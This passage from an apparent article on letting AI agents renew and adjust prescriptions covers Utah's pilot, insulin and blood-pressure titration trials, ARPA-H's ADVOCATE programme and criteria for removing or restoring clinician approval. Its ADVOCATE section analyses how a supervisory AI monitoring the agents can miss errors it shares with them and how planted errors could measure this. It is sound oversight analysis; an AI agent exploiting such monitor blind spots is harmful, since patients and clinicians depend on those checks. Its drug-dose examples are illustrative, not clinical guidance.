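| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 5,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 | About 10,000 |
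| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 50,000 |

The earlier calculation of expected harm put the chance of a metformin overdose from two overlapping prescriptions at 1 in 2,000. Ruling out a higher rate would take 6,000 reviewed metformin changes without such an overdose, and reviews of other kinds of action would not count toward that total. Utah's first phase covers 250 patients and 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug on average. Even if 25 of those patients took metformin and none had an overdose, the overdose rate for that drug could still be as high as 11%.

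Random sampling afterwards is also poor at finding rare errors. If the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error a month, a 5% to 10% sample will take 10 to 20 months on average to include one. A hospital would learn more by checking every patient who has an abnormal blood test, an emergency visit or a pharmacist's query soon after the agent acts.

### Renewing a drug and adjusting one

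A renewal repeats a decision that a clinician has already made for the patient, whereas a dose change is a new decision. Doctronic's pilot includes no dose changes, so even if it completed all three phases without a serious error, it wouldn't show that an AI system can change doses safely.

Better evidence comes from trials in which a clinician sets the rules once and someone or something else applies them. Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford (2023) randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or a voice assistant that adjusted their long-acting insulin following a protocol set by their clinician. Patients using the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. Most of those in usual care hadn't reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) tested d-Nav, a handheld device that calculates insulin doses, in 181 people. HbA1c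 fell by 1.0 percentage point with the device and 0.3 points without it, and low blood glucose was about equally common in both groups.

Some insulin pumps change the dose every few minutes in response to a glucose sensor. Yogish Kudva and colleagues (2025) compared such a pump with patients' usual insulin treatment in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and 0.3 without it. No clinician could approve each dose change, so insulin is the clearest case in which clinicians have to approve the rules the device follows instead.

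The closest trial for blood pressure is TASMIN-SR, which used no dosing software. In this British trial of 552 people with high blood pressure and diabetes, CKD or cardiovascular disease, one group measured their own pressure at home and raised their medication according to a plan agreed with their doctor. After a year, their systolic pressure was 9.2 mmHg lower than in the group receiving usual care.

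These results support a narrow kind of autonomy. Insulin acts within hours or days, and patients can measure its effect with a cheap home test. They can also measure lisinopril's effect on blood pressure at home, but detecting a rise in potassium usually takes a laboratory test. No language model chose the dose in any of the trials, and the Stanford trial was far too small to detect rare harms.

They do suggest a middle course between signing every order and signing none. The invented patient's doctor could sign one plan for her lisinopril, allowing the agent to raise the dose from 10 mg to 20 mg and then 40 mg. Each step would require home readings above the target, a potassium result of 5.0 or lower from the past two weeks, a creatinine rise of no more than 30% since the last step, and no report of fainting or vomiting. If any result were missing, the agent would have to ask the doctor,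 and the plan would expire after three months. This is much closer to approval as Liu and Liu define it than a policy for every patient, because the doctor has considered this patient and these doses.

### ADVOCATE

The most ambitious attempt to go beyond fixed protocols is ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of medical research. It pays developers to build AI agents meant to look after people with heart failure and adjust their medication. A second AI system supervises the agents, and independent evaluators test them. Developers must submit their agent to the FDA within 24 months of the award, so the programme's timetable includes federal review, unlike that of Utah's pilots.

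Heart failure is a demanding test for an agent, and it is relevant to nephrology because its standard treatments include ACE inhibitors, SGLT2 inhibitors and mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists. Adjusting these drugs carries the same risks of high potassium and falling eGFR as treating the invented patient.

Like a human reviewer, the supervisory AI is useful only if it doesn't share the agent's mistakes. Suppose 1% of the agent's dose changes are seriously wrong. If the supervisor catches 90% of these errors, 1 in 1,000 dose changes will be a serious error that it missed. The rate rises to 1 in 200 if the supervisor catches only half because both systems read the same incomplete record. Evaluators could measure the share it catches by planting errors, including some that only a source outside the agent's record would reveal. Confirming the rate of 1 in 1,000 would still take about 3,000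 independently reviewed changes with no serious error, and ten changes in one patient provide less evidence than one change in each of ten patients.

### Moving an action down a tier, and back

A hospital that wants to drop approval for an action should be able to show that:

- It can write the action as a rule, with a named drug or test, a permitted range and a defined group of patients.
- The agent has all the recent results that the rule needs, and asks for approval when one is missing.
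- Someone will notice a mistake within days or weeks and can undo it.
- Reviewers who don't work for the vendor, and who can see the full record, have checked enough cases of this same action to rule out a serious error rate that the hospital chose beforehand.
- Waiting for signatures harms patients more than the reviews help them.
- A named clinician has agreed to answer for the agent's actions, and the patient's own doctor hears about each one.

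Agents should move to acting without approval of each case in stages, as in Utah. For a drug that acts slowly, a sensible first stage is for a doctor to review every case the next morning, because a doctor who spots a wrong metformin dose can call the patient after only one or two tablets. Next-morning review doesn't work for a contrast scan, because the scan has already been done.

Restoring approval should be much easier than removing it. After one serious error or one missed hard stop, the hospital should restore approval for that action the same day, before anyone has worked out the cause. For smaller problems, it should set a limit in advance. If the hospital accepts disagreement in 3% of cases and reviews 100 cases a month, eight or more disagreements in a month is a reasonable trigger, because that many would occur by chance in only about 1% of months. Approval should also return for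 any patient who is admitted to hospital or develops AKI, even while the agent continues to act without approval for everyone else.

Any important change to the agent should also restart the count. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some of its referrals too cautious. That may be right for patients, but a system with looser thresholds will approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, and the earlier reviews don't show how well it handles those cases. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls the general problem "scope creep". Once a hospital or state has accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the original system faced.

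The invented patient's blood test after a lisinopril increase best meets these conditions for acting without approval, since doctors already authorise such tests through standing protocols. An agent might also request an electronic nephrology consultation like those in the Pennsylvania trial, because the patient's doctor remains free to ignore the advice. The lisinopril dose steps could come next, under a signed plan. Starting her first SGLT2 inhibitor should still need a signature, because no clinician has yet decided she should take one.
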